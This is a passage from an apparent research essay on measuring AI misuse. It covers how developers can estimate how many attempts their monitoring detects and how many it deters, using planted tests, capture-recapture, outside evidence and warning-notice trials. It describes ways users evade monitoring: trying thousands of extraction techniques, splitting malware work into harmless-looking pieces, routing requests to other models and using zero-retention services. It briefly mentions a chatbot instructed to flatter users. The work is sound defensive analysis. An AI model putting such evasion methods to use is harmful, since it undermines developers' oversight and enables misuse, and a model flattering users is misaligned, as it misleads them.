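Estimating missed attempts requires different evidence from estimating deterred ones. A missed attempt passed through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for it there. If the developer can estimate q, the fraction of attempts it detects, it can divide its detections by q to estimate whether people made 100 attempts or 5,000. It still won't know whether monitoring deterred another 900 people.

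### Planting known cases

The most direct way to estimate q, the share of misuse attempts that monitoring detects, is to have testers imitate misuse through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many attempts are detected. If 100 out of 200 are detected, q is about 50%, give or take 7 percentage points, and 50 real detections imply roughly 90 to 115 real attempts. The method is much less precise when detection is poor. If only 2 of the 200 are detected, the best estimate of q is 1%, but anything from about 0.1% to 3.6% is plausible, so 50 real detections could mean anywhere from about 1,400 to 40,000 real attempts.

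A larger sample reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't make the testers behave like attackers, who search for methods that work. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had succeeded. If Anthropic had tested its defences on a random sample of the original techniques, it would have greatly overestimated how well they would work against that campaign. These defences were meant to block extraction, but attackers can select techniques that avoid detection in the same way.

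Tests that are too obvious have a similar effect. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building malware, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the group broke the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. A developer should therefore estimate q separately for each method of attack. To combine these estimates, it needs to know how often attackers use each method, which is hard to learn for methods that its monitoring misses. An average over planted tests will usually overestimate q for skilled attackers.

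### Reading a random sample

Reviewers can also read randomly chosen conversations, whether or not the monitoring flagged them. This way they don't have to guess attackers' methods in advance, but misuse is so rare that most samples contain none.

Suppose users hold 100 million conversations in a month and 1,000 of them involve misuse. Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations have a 90% chance of finding nothing. As a rule of thumb, reviewers who find nothing in n conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Here the limit is 0.03%, or 30,000 conversations a month, which is correct but not very useful when the real number is 1,000. They would have to read about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

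Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem than the small number of cases they find. If reviewers wrongly label one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as misuse, a sample of 10,000 will produce about ten false cases and, on average, 0.1 real ones. Scaling this up to all traffic would give an estimate of 100,000 cases, nearly all of them false. A second reviewer therefore has to check every conversation labelled as misuse.

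The developer can find more cases for the same amount of reading by concentrating on conversations that its software rated as moderately suspicious. If reviewers read one in ten of those and one in 100,000 of the rest, each case they find counts as ten in the first group and as 100,000 in the second. A single case found in the second group would then outweigh everything else, so the estimate could jump from month to month. Reading whole accounts instead of single conversations helps reviewers detect tasks that a user splits across conversations, but not tasks also split across accounts.

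### Rescanning old traffic

A developer that builds a better detector can run it on stored conversations, where users can't adapt to it because they have already sent their messages.

Suppose the old detector found 50 attempts in a month. A rescan with the new detector finds 45 of those and another 30. Users therefore made at least 80 attempts, and the old detector's q was at most 50/80, or 62.5%. The new detector missed five known attempts, so it probably missed some unknown ones too. If the developer trained the new detector on cases that the old one had found, the two may miss mostly the same attempts, and the rescan will make the old detector look better than it was.

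### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two detectors that examine the same traffic.

Suppose one detector finds 120 attempts, the other finds 80, and 24 attempts are on both lists. The second detector found 24 of the 120 attempts on the first list, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all attempts, its own 80 must be 20% of the total, so the total is 400:

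attempts made = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The two lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different attempts, which leaves an estimated 224 that neither detector found. Because the lists share only 24 attempts, chance alone could make the estimate too high or too low by about 110.

*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) summarises the standard assumptions. The population must not change during the study, the researcher must be able to match individuals across the lists, and everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. A developer can easily violate the first assumption by banning users as soon as one detector finds them. The other detector then has less chance to find the same people, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Running both detectors on stored conversations avoids this. Matching can fail if one list records accounts and the other records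 payment cards. If the developer fails to recognise 6 of the 24 shared cases, the estimate rises from 400 to 533.

The assumption that every attempt is equally likely to be detected causes the most trouble, because some attempts are easier for any detector to find. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that such differences make two lists dependent even if neither detector influences the other. Medical researchers often encounter this problem. For example, *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) mentions that hospital records and death certificates both tend to include the more severe cases of cancer. According to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017), this kind of dependence makes the estimated total too low.

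Suppose users made 800 attempts, and two detectors found 120 and 80 of them. If the detectors were independent, they would be expected to have 12 attempts in common. If they respond to the same suspicious wording and the overlap is 24 instead, the formula, which multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, gives 400, half the true number. Two classifiers that a developer trained on the same past cases are likely to overlap in this way. A classifier that reads conversations and a system that examines payments and network connections would be a better pair, although a careless attacker may trigger both.

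Both detectors may miss skilled attackers. Suppose there are 400 careless attempts, and the detectors independently find 30% and 20% of them. Their lists will contain 120 and 80 attempts, with 24 in common, as before. Adding 600 or 9,600 attempts that neither detector can recognise wouldn't change the lists, so they are equally consistent with totals of 400, 1,000 or 10,000. A third detector could reveal that the first two overlap more than independent detectors would, but it can't reveal attempts that all three miss.

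*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that this problem affects every version of the method. Each relies on an assumption that can't be tested with the data, and models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper concludes that researchers who can't justify such an assumption shouldn't publish an estimate at all. A developer can still make the weaker claim that the estimate of 400 is more likely to be too low than too high, if it has matched the cases carefully and removed false positives, and if its detectors tend to catch and miss the same attempts.

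Researchers have used capture-recapture on people who were deliberately hiding. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013), by the economist Peter Ormosi, found that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels. Ormosi used software designed for animal populations to analyse the years in which investigations discovered each of 588 firms that the European Commission caught between 1985 and 2009. The method depends on investigators recognising a firm when they catch it again. A banned AI user who returns under a new identity looks like a new person, so a developer that used repeat detections in this way could greatly overestimate the number of offenders.

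### Deciding what counts as an attempt

All these methods work only if someone can tell an attempt from legitimate use, which is often impossible in biology. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. It describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and some as having notable dual-use potential, meaning that the work could be used for both good and harm. It doesn't say how many had this potential, and it doesn't claim that the scientists in its five detailed case studies intended harm. Since an attempt requires intent, the 35 efforts may include several attempts or none.

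This uncertainty can disappear when other people repeat the figure. Scripps News described all 35 or so efforts as involving potentially concerning activity, though it also reported that Anthropic was unsure of the researchers' intent. The Washington Examiner went further in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. It wrote that scientists in the case studies had used the company's models for that purpose, which Anthropic does not say. Anyone who estimated misuse from news coverage could count dozens of attempts, though the original report does not establish any.

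The user may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in that position who asked an AI system for help would not be making an attempt as defined here, but the programme's directors would be making one through the scientist.

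Labelling errors can make a capture-recapture estimate too high or too low. Suppose that 40 of the 120 cases on the first list and 20 of the 80 on the second were legitimate research, including 4 that were on both. The corrected estimate is 80 × 60 / 20, or 240 attempts instead of 400. But if the only errors were that both detectors flagged the same 12 vaccine researchers, the corrected estimate is 108 × 68 / 12, or 612.

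Appeals give a rough idea of how often a developer bans users by mistake. Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans and 11% of appeals. If wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than others, and Anthropic decides appeals correctly, the true error rate lies between these two percentages, which is equivalent to between 42,000 and 1.2 million accounts. The total also includes bans for breaking Anthropic's commercial terms or regional restrictions, so this range is a poor guide to the error rate for any one category of misuse.

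A developer can measure disagreement between reviewers by having two of them label each case independently. It can then publish separate counts of clear, probable and uncertain attempts, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the doubtful ones.

### Why banned accounts are not a sample

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined the 832 accounts mentioned in the first section, which Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They classified the users' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic's software or investigators noticed, that Anthropic banned, and that left enough detail for the researchers to identify the techniques. These were only a subset of the accounts banned in that period (Anthropic, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of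 AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

This selection can make skilled attackers seem much rarer than they are. If careless and skilled attackers each make 1,000 attempts, and monitoring detects 50% of the careless attempts and 2% of the skilled ones, skilled attackers make half of the attempts but account for less than 4% of the detections. The requirement for detail may also have skewed the sample. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Agents tend to leave longer records than brief chats, so the true share among all attackers could be much lower.

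The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attempts or people. In its September report, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group developing software for Russian attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

Trends in banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers gave each user a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of users scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but also observed users asking for more help inside networks they had already broken into.

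Better detection alone could raise the share of detected accounts that belong to higher-risk users. Suppose lower-risk and higher-risk users are always equally numerous, and the monitoring always finds 40% of the lower-risk ones. If it finds 20% of the higher-risk users in the first half and 51% in the second, their share of the detected accounts rises from 33% to 56% with no change in who is using the system. The shift in techniques can't rule out this explanation, because it was observed in the same detected accounts. Running the newer detectors on the older traffic could rule it out, if the developer had kept that traffic.

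The risk score also doesn't measure intent. Guru and colleagues add its components instead of multiplying them, so that a case can score highly even if one component is missing. They give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. Adding the components is sensible for deciding which cases need attention, but a count of high scores would include people who never attempted misuse.

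Harrington and Wei faced the same problem in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, and they bounded the bias by modelling how cartels form, collapse and get discovered. A developer could similarly calculate how its results would change if skilled attackers were five or fifty times harder to find. Without such a calculation, the 832 accounts provide a minimum count and a useful collection of techniques for planted tests, though those tests would cover only techniques that Anthropic had already noticed.

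### Traffic that nobody can examine

A developer can't rescan conversations it has deleted. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including for most organisations whose earlier agreements had it store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when a user tries hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this policy in November 2026. Older models stay under the customer's existing terms.

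Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Later rescans with a new detector are therefore incomplete and also misleading, because most of the conversations left from an earlier month will be ones the old detector flagged, and the new detector will find few that the old one missed.

The policy also limits random review. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it retains from these organisations except through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A slower and more thorough AI model could examine a random sample instead, but it might miss the same cases as the first detector.

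OpenAI has chosen to keep offering zero data retention, under which it doesn't store customers' content after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but don't see the conversation unless the customer shares it.

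Planted tests would still work in such a system, because the tester knows what the request was and only has to check whether an alert arrived. Two automated detectors could also report how many cases they both flagged. But OpenAI couldn't check whether those cases were misuse, so it would have to accept the detectors' labels or rely on its customers to check.

These arrangements protect hospitals, banks and other organisations with good reasons for secrecy, but they can also protect attackers. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after Anthropic's bans its users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. A detection rate measured on stored traffic may therefore overstate how often developers catch the people who most want to avoid detection. A developer should state what share of its traffic the estimate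 covers and should not apply it to the rest.

### Looking outside the platform

A person who was deterred may have used another model, committed the crime without AI, or given up. To estimate how many people were deterred, a developer needs evidence from outside its own system. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a blog post on threat intelligence, discusses several possible sources and predicts that some of the most useful ones will deteriorate. Offender interviews and expert estimates are other possible sources.

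| Source | What it can bound | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks traced to AI | The minimum number of AI-assisted attacks | Gets weaker as attackers learn to hide their use of AI |
| Criminal forums | The minimum level of interest among people who talk openly | Until discussion moves to private channels |
| Decoy systems | Attacks on the decoys, whichever model the attacker used | Possibly for many years |
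| Offender interviews | No total, but they can reveal why people avoided a system | As long as offenders will talk |
| Expert estimates | A range for N, usually a wide one | Needs updating as AI systems improve |

Investigators can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI because malware contacts a language model while it runs, or because the attack proceeded faster than a human could type. In a few cases they have gained access to the attacker's servers and found instructions for an AI agent. If they can trace an attack to a particular developer's model, the case also tests that developer's monitoring. Suppose investigators trace 30 attacks to the model and the monitoring had already found 12. This suggests a q of 40%, from evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own detectors. The figure is probably too high, because attackers who leave traces for a victim to find may also be careless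 when using the AI system. The sample will also be small, because the blog post cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, and many investigations don't go far enough to establish whether AI was involved.

Forum posts provide evidence about some people who avoid the monitored system, but they are a poor measure of what people actually do, and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues could not count those who stayed away. Decoy systems record attackers' actions directly. The blog post suggests using them to attract AI agents, which would also reveal attacks by agents running on private open-weight models. A developer would still have to estimate how many attacks occur for each one that hits a decoy.

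Interviewers can ask convicted fraudsters which AI systems they considered and why they rejected them, information that no log contains. However, these interviews miss people who were deterred from crime altogether, and the offenders who take part may exaggerate their caution or skill.

AI developers rarely see people diverting requests before they arrive. The chikungunya platform's developer used Claude to write code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic could observe this only because the developer also used Claude for programming. The diverted requests don't count as deterred, since the aim was to avoid refusals, but they would still have lowered a count of attempts on Claude.

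### Asking experts for N

Expert judgement may be the only way to estimate the rarest and most harmful attempts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines historical cases, comparisons with other kinds of events, forecasts and interviews to estimate the risk that an individual or very small group will engineer a virus and start an epidemic. Historical cases are a reasonable basis for estimating N, because the monitoring of AI systems could not have deterred anyone in them.

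Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups and estimates how many people in each would try to make a virus in a given year:

| Group | People | Would try each year, per million | Would try each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and the total is about 2.6 people a year, including those without the skills to succeed. Three-quarters of them are in the least qualified group. If that group's rate were 0.03 per million instead of 0.01, the total would rise to 6.6, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish between such small rates. N also depends on the AI system. In Righetti's scenario with highly capable AI assistance, the rates for the two larger groups double and the total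 rises to about 5.

His own ranges are wide. He estimates that 89,000 people (90% range 23,000 to 405,000) could currently engineer such a virus, and that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%). Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records gave a similar median of 0.1%, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they were reviewing his report.

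### Putting the two sides together

Once a developer has an estimate of the attempts made and a range for N, it can calculate a range for d, the deterred share. Suppose it estimates from the two detectors that 400 attempts were made, and from outside evidence that N is between 500 and 4,000. Then d is between 20% (1 − 400/500) and 90% (1 − 400/4,000). Since 400 is probably too low, both percentages are probably too high. If there were actually 500 or more attempts, the lower end falls to zero.

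Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi narrowed the range for cartels in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* by using legal cartels to approximate what companies would do without enforcement. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters two-thirds of the potential harm. On conservative assumptions, it deters at least half, or seven times as much as authorities detect. Those last two figures imply that about 7% of the potential harm is detected and 43% goes undetected, so, measured by harm, d is 50% and q is about 14%. Davies and Ormosi also concluded, from cautious estimates, that authorities detect at most a sixth of the total harm.

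AI misuse has no obvious equivalent of a legal cartel. People who run an open-weight model privately are not monitored, but they leave no public record of their requests. They also differ from users of the monitored system in skill, equipment and motive, so even a complete record of their requests would not show what the monitored users would have done without monitoring.

Changes in detections over time can also help to show whether monitoring deters misuse. If a developer improves its detection and deters nobody, detections should rise and stay high, but if word spreads and people stop trying, detections should rise and then fall. Cartel researchers have used changes in policy for a similar purpose. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) applied a theoretical model to every indictment and similar filing over 20 years and found results consistent with leniency having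 improved both detection and deterrence. For an AI developer, a later fall could also mean that attackers had learned to evade the new detector. Repeating the planted tests with methods that attackers developed after the change would help to distinguish evasion from deterrence.

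## Experiments that isolate a deterrent effect

An experiment can separate deterrence from other causes of a fall in misuse. A researcher gives one group of people a reason to expect to be caught, gives a similar group no such reason, and compares how many in each attempt misuse. If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, news events, rival models and other outside influences should affect both groups about equally.

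The treatment has to change p, people's own estimate of the chance of being caught, without changing how the provider blocks requests or removes users. Otherwise, a stricter filter or extra bans in the warned group could explain a fall in misuse. The researcher also needs a measure of misuse that the warning doesn't distort. A count of flagged requests is unsuitable if warned users start to disguise their requests.

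No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about monitoring reduces misuse of an AI service. The most useful evidence comes from studies of hacked computers, a fake pornography site, paid denial-of-service attacks and stolen cars. Each of these studies meets some of these conditions.

### Warnings to intruders already inside

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers solely to be attacked. Some, chosen at random, showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. Intruders who saw the banner made shorter visits, but they did not leave immediately and they came back just as often as those who did not see it.

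Intruders saw the banner only after breaking in, so the experiments couldn't show whether it would deter a first attempt. They could measure return visits, and there was no sign that the banner prevented them. The shorter visits are an example of restrictive deterrence, which leaves the deterred share, d, unchanged. A banner can't deter a program, so it also matters whether the intruders were human. In *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*, a university press release (Roberts, 2014), Maimon said that they were people sitting at a computer, not networks of hijacked machines.

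A later experiment led by Theodore Wilson tested a surveillance banner on 660 computers at a large US university. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reported that intruders broke into each computer about 4.5 times whether or not it had a banner. Among visits that lasted more than 50 seconds, intruders who saw the banner were 8% less likely to type any commands. The banner may affect who stays that long, which weakens the comparison. If it drives nervous intruders away sooner, the remaining intruders who saw it are no longer similar to those who didn't.

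CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, classes these banners as ineffective. One of its examples is close to what an AI developer might write: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded".

The nearest AI equivalent of the banner is a notice that appears during a conversation. It might cut some misuse short without reducing the number of people who try. The effect could also be weakest for the most capable models, because people accept more risk for a larger expected gain (G). Maimon and colleagues found that the banner shortened return visits less on computers with a large bandwidth, which are presumably worth more to an intruder. Many AI users also send requests through their own software and never look at the developer's website, so to reach them the developer would have to put the notice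 somewhere they do read, such as the sign-up page or the bill.

### Warnings before the first step

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) tested whether warning people before they act changes their decision to go ahead, which is the decision that d describes. They built a fake website that offered free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 participants, men aged 18 to 32 who were trying to reach the site, were randomly assigned to three groups. One group went straight to the landing page, a second first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and a third saw the same warning with an animation. Of the men who got no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who saw the animation.

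If the warned men would otherwise have tried at the same rate as the unwarned men, the text warning deterred 28% of those who would have tried (1 − 43/60), and the animated warning deterred 37%. With about 176 men in each group, the 17-point difference between the text warning and no warning could be off by 10 points, and the 5-point difference between the two warnings may be due to chance. CrimeSolutions rates such warnings as effective, based on this trial and an earlier one with a different decoy site.

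The outcome was a click, which the site recorded in the same way for everyone and a warned visitor couldn't disguise. The warning's effect is harder to interpret because the message told the men that something was a crime but did not say that anyone was watching. Some may have turned back because they feared being caught, and others because they felt ashamed or disliked the interruption. Showing the unwarned group a neutral message would have ruled out the interruption as an explanation. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, a follow-up trial with 474 men, compared therapeutic messages with a deterrent one, which can help show whether the threat itself matters.

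A developer could show a similar warning when people open an account. The 28% probably overstates the effect on organised fraud, because a man who turns back from an unfamiliar website loses little, while a fraudster who turns back may lose an income. The trial also doesn't show whether the men who turned back went to another site.

### Police adverts and takedowns

Booter services, which typically cost $10 to $20 a month, flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told young people searching for these services that such attacks are illegal. Only people in the UK saw the adverts, so the United States is a natural comparison.

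Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks using data from decoy machines that booters had unknowingly used to carry them out. They set the UK and US totals to 100 in June 2016 and fitted straight lines to the later figures. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the UK advertising campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1. UK attacks began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped.

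The adverts did not close any service or block anyone's access, so they come closer than most police action to changing only what people believed. But the study compared two countries without randomisation, and other events in the UK could have affected the result. On 19 December 2017, just before the campaign, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over a large booter called vDOS. Attacks on the UK were 20% below the expected level for three weeks around that date. Such a brief effect is unlikely to explain seven or eight months without growth, though the case may have contributed. The data also record the location of victims but not of attackers, so the comparison relies on the assumption that most attackers choose targets in their own country.

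Attacks also fell clearly after takedowns, but these falls are poor evidence of deterrence, because some customers may have been frightened while others couldn't find a working booter. In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and seized 15 domain names, which took seven services offline. Attacks worldwide were about 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. Enforcement can also provoke people. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% after an operation led by the Dutch police closed a service called Webstresser, and Collier and colleagues interpret the rise as reprisals. They found the falls in the data first and then matched them to known events, so some matches could be coincidences, and they don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

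Booter users tell each other that the attacks are harmless and effectively legal. The researchers think the adverts undermined this belief among people who had not yet started, and doubt that they worked by making people weigh the risk of arrest. A similar message might work for AI misuse that beginners regard as a joke, such as making fake nude images of classmates, but not for ransomware gangs, who already know that their attacks are harmful and illegal.

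The study's outcome measure is worth copying because a decoy records an attack regardless of which booter sold it, so customers who merely changed supplier were not counted as deterred. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues), a later study of a global takedown, also used visits to the seized websites, which show how many people were still looking for the service.

### Protection that offenders cannot see

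*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police activate the transmitter and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so a car with a transmitter is no less likely to be stolen than the others, but each transmitter makes every car in the city riskier to steal.

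Lojack's car transmitters were introduced in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so researchers could compare cities with and without them. The data covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, lecture slides on the study. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the institute's working paper, reports that every three transmitters in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived. The owners who paid for the transmitters received less than 10% of the total benefit.

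Only about 2% of an area's cars had a transmitter after five years, but repeat offenders were likely to come across one. According to the lecture slides, if 3% of cars are protected, a gang that steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one protected car. The same arithmetic makes a weak monitor effective against a user who needs many answers.

The study can't separate deterrence from the removal of offenders. Police made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had a transmitter, and in Los Angeles they broke up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars. A rough calculation suggests that removal alone might explain much of the fall in thefts. The slides give 1.8 thefts a year per 100 residents in Lojack cities. If there was one car for every two residents, thieves stole about 3.6% of cars each year. At that rate, every three protected cars suffered about 0.11 thefts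 a year and prevented about one, so about nine thefts were prevented for each protected car stolen. A single raid on a busy workshop could prevent more than nine.

Lojack also didn't enter cities at random. Its cities had one and a half times as much car theft as the average city in the data, and rates that high might have fallen anyway. But rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, which makes a general improvement in policing a less likely explanation for the fall in car theft.

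In four Mexican states, Ford fitted Lojack to certain models and its dealers advertised which ones, so thieves could tell which cars were protected. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, or 119 thefts a year. But thieves stole 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without Lojack, so about 18% of the reduction came from thefts moving to other states.

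An AI developer can imitate the hidden version by announcing that it examines some accounts more closely without revealing which. The analogy is imperfect because an attacker can open several cheap accounts and see which ones get banned, whereas a car thief can't safely test which cars have a transmitter. Open-weight models resemble the Mexican cars outside the scheme, because everyone can see that they have no protection.

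### Warnings that AI services have tried

Researchers have tested notices to AI users for purposes other than deterring misuse. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Each person was randomly assigned to see no banner, a statement that the chatbot was not human, a warning about flattery, or the same warning with a description of flattery's harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A trial of a monitoring notice should therefore measure what people do, since a survey might show only that they had read the notice.

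*Safety Nudges* (2026) showed risk warnings to paid volunteers who used ChatGPT or Claude with a browser extension. The study acknowledges that differences between weeks may reflect changes in people's tasks or their growing awareness of being studied. It also cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see them repeatedly. A test of deterrence therefore needs an unwarned group over the same period and a follow-up that continues after the novelty of the warnings wears off.

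The closest experiment is probably *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), in which one group of writers read that a detector would check their text for signs of AI. The notice sensibly didn't explain how to avoid detection, but it also didn't suggest that detection had any consequence. Without a loss from being caught (C), the decision condition gives no reason to expect deterrence.

Changes in company policy could provide natural experiments. For example, after the Tumbler Ridge killings, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police. However, the news reached everybody at about the same time, along with coverage of the killings, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of misuse before and after the change.

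### Designing a trial of a monitoring notice

A developer could run the missing experiment on its own accounts. One group of users would see a notice that software and staff check for serious misuse, that the developer closes offenders' accounts, and that it may inform the police. A second group would see a notice of the same size about something neutral, such as the model's tendency to make mistakes, so that both groups are interrupted in the same way. A third group could see a reminder that fraud is a crime, with no mention of monitoring. If misuse fell just as much in the third group as in the first, the cause would be the reminder about the law and not the mention of monitoring.

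Everything in the monitoring notice has to be true. Both groups keep the same filters and the same rules for bans, and the staff who decide on bans must not know which notice a user saw. Accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device should go into the same group, because they may belong to the same person.

Bans can distort the result even if both groups face the same rules. If the notice works, the group that doesn't see it will attempt more misuse and lose more members to bans. Those bans will reduce the group's later attempts and make the notice look less effective. The developer can avoid this by counting the people who make at least one attempt, rather than the number of attempts, so that the later attempts a ban prevents don't affect the total.

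The developer measures the outcome by running a separate detector on stored conversations, as far as the law and its own terms allow. Users don't know about this detector, so they can't adapt to it specifically. Two reviewers then check each case without knowing which group the user is in.

This design measures the effect of a notice, which is smaller than the effect of monitoring if many users already suspect they are monitored. Suppose there would be 1,000 attempts without monitoring, and the developer's reputation already deters 400 of them. If the notice cuts the remaining 600 by 30%, to 420, the trial measures a 30% effect, but d is now 58%. To measure all of d, the developer would have to convince some users that nobody was monitoring them, which would invite misuse.

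### How many accounts the trial needs

The size of the trial depends on how common misuse is. Let r₀ be the share of accounts with a detected case when there is no monitoring notice, and r₁ the share when there is one. The usual approximation for rare events is

accounts in each group = 7.85 × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)²

The factor of 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level if the effect is real. Suppose the hidden detector finds 1 case per 100,000 accounts without the notice, and the notice cuts this by 30%, to 0.7. Each group then needs about 15 million accounts, and the developer would expect about 150 cases in the group without the notice and 105 in the group with it.

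| Cases detected without the notice | Accounts per group to detect a 30% fall | Accounts per group to detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 accounts | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 per 100,000 accounts | 15 million | 150 million |
| 1 per million accounts | 150 million | 1.5 billion |
| 1 per 100 million accounts | 15 billion | 150 billion |

A large developer could therefore test the effect on common misuse such as fraud, but not on rare catastrophic misuse. At 1 case per 100 million accounts, the trial would need 30 billion accounts across the two groups, several times the number of people alive. With 500 million accounts in each group, the expected number of cases would be five without the notice and 3.5 with it. Even if the notice deterred everyone and the result was five cases against none, this would be weak evidence of deterrence, because if the notice had no effect, all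 five cases would still fall in the group without it one time in 32.

Running the trial longer would add cases, but if those five took a year to accumulate, reaching 150 would take 30 years. The developer could instead count something more common, such as questions about making a virus more transmissible. Most people who ask such questions are probably legitimate scientists, so a fall in the number of questions might mean that the notice had deterred only scientists.

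The calculation assumes that every case is genuine. If reviewers also wrongly confirmed 50 legitimate users in each group, the expected counts would be 200 and 155, and the power would drop from about 80% to 67%. An experiment whose hidden detector finds only half of the attempts needs twice as many accounts as one with a perfect detector.

If users are likely to discuss the notice with each other, the developer can introduce it region by region in random order and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. This needs more accounts, because adding users within each region doesn't average out the differences between regions. Suppose each region has 1.5 million accounts and the underlying rate of misuse typically varies by a quarter from one region to another. A simple comparison would then need about 19 regions in each group, or roughly 28 million accounts instead of 15 million.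 Comparing each region with its own past could reduce the number needed.

### When hiding looks like stopping

The most serious threat to the trial is that warned users may hide their misuse better. Suppose 300 people in each group attempt misuse, and the notice deters nobody. The detector finds half of the attempts in the unwarned group, or 150. In the warned group, people split up their tasks and choose innocent wording, so it finds only 35%, or 105. The developer would get the same counts if the notice deterred 30% of attempts and the detector still found half of the rest.

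The hidden detector only partly solves this problem, because a disguise meant for one detector may also fool another. Comparing the two detectors shows roughly how much misuse is being concealed. If cases found by the ordinary monitor fall by 40% but cases found by the hidden one fall by only 10%, most of the apparent deterrence is probably concealment. Attempts are then unlikely to have fallen by much more than 10%, and may have fallen by less if some users evaded both detectors.

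The developer should also plant test attempts that use the disguises found in the warned group, and estimate the detection probability (q) separately for each group. The best check is a measure that doesn't depend on conversations. In a trial by region, the developer could use victims' reports of fraud, much as Collier and colleagues counted attacks instead of orders. These reports include crimes committed without AI, so only a large effect would be visible.

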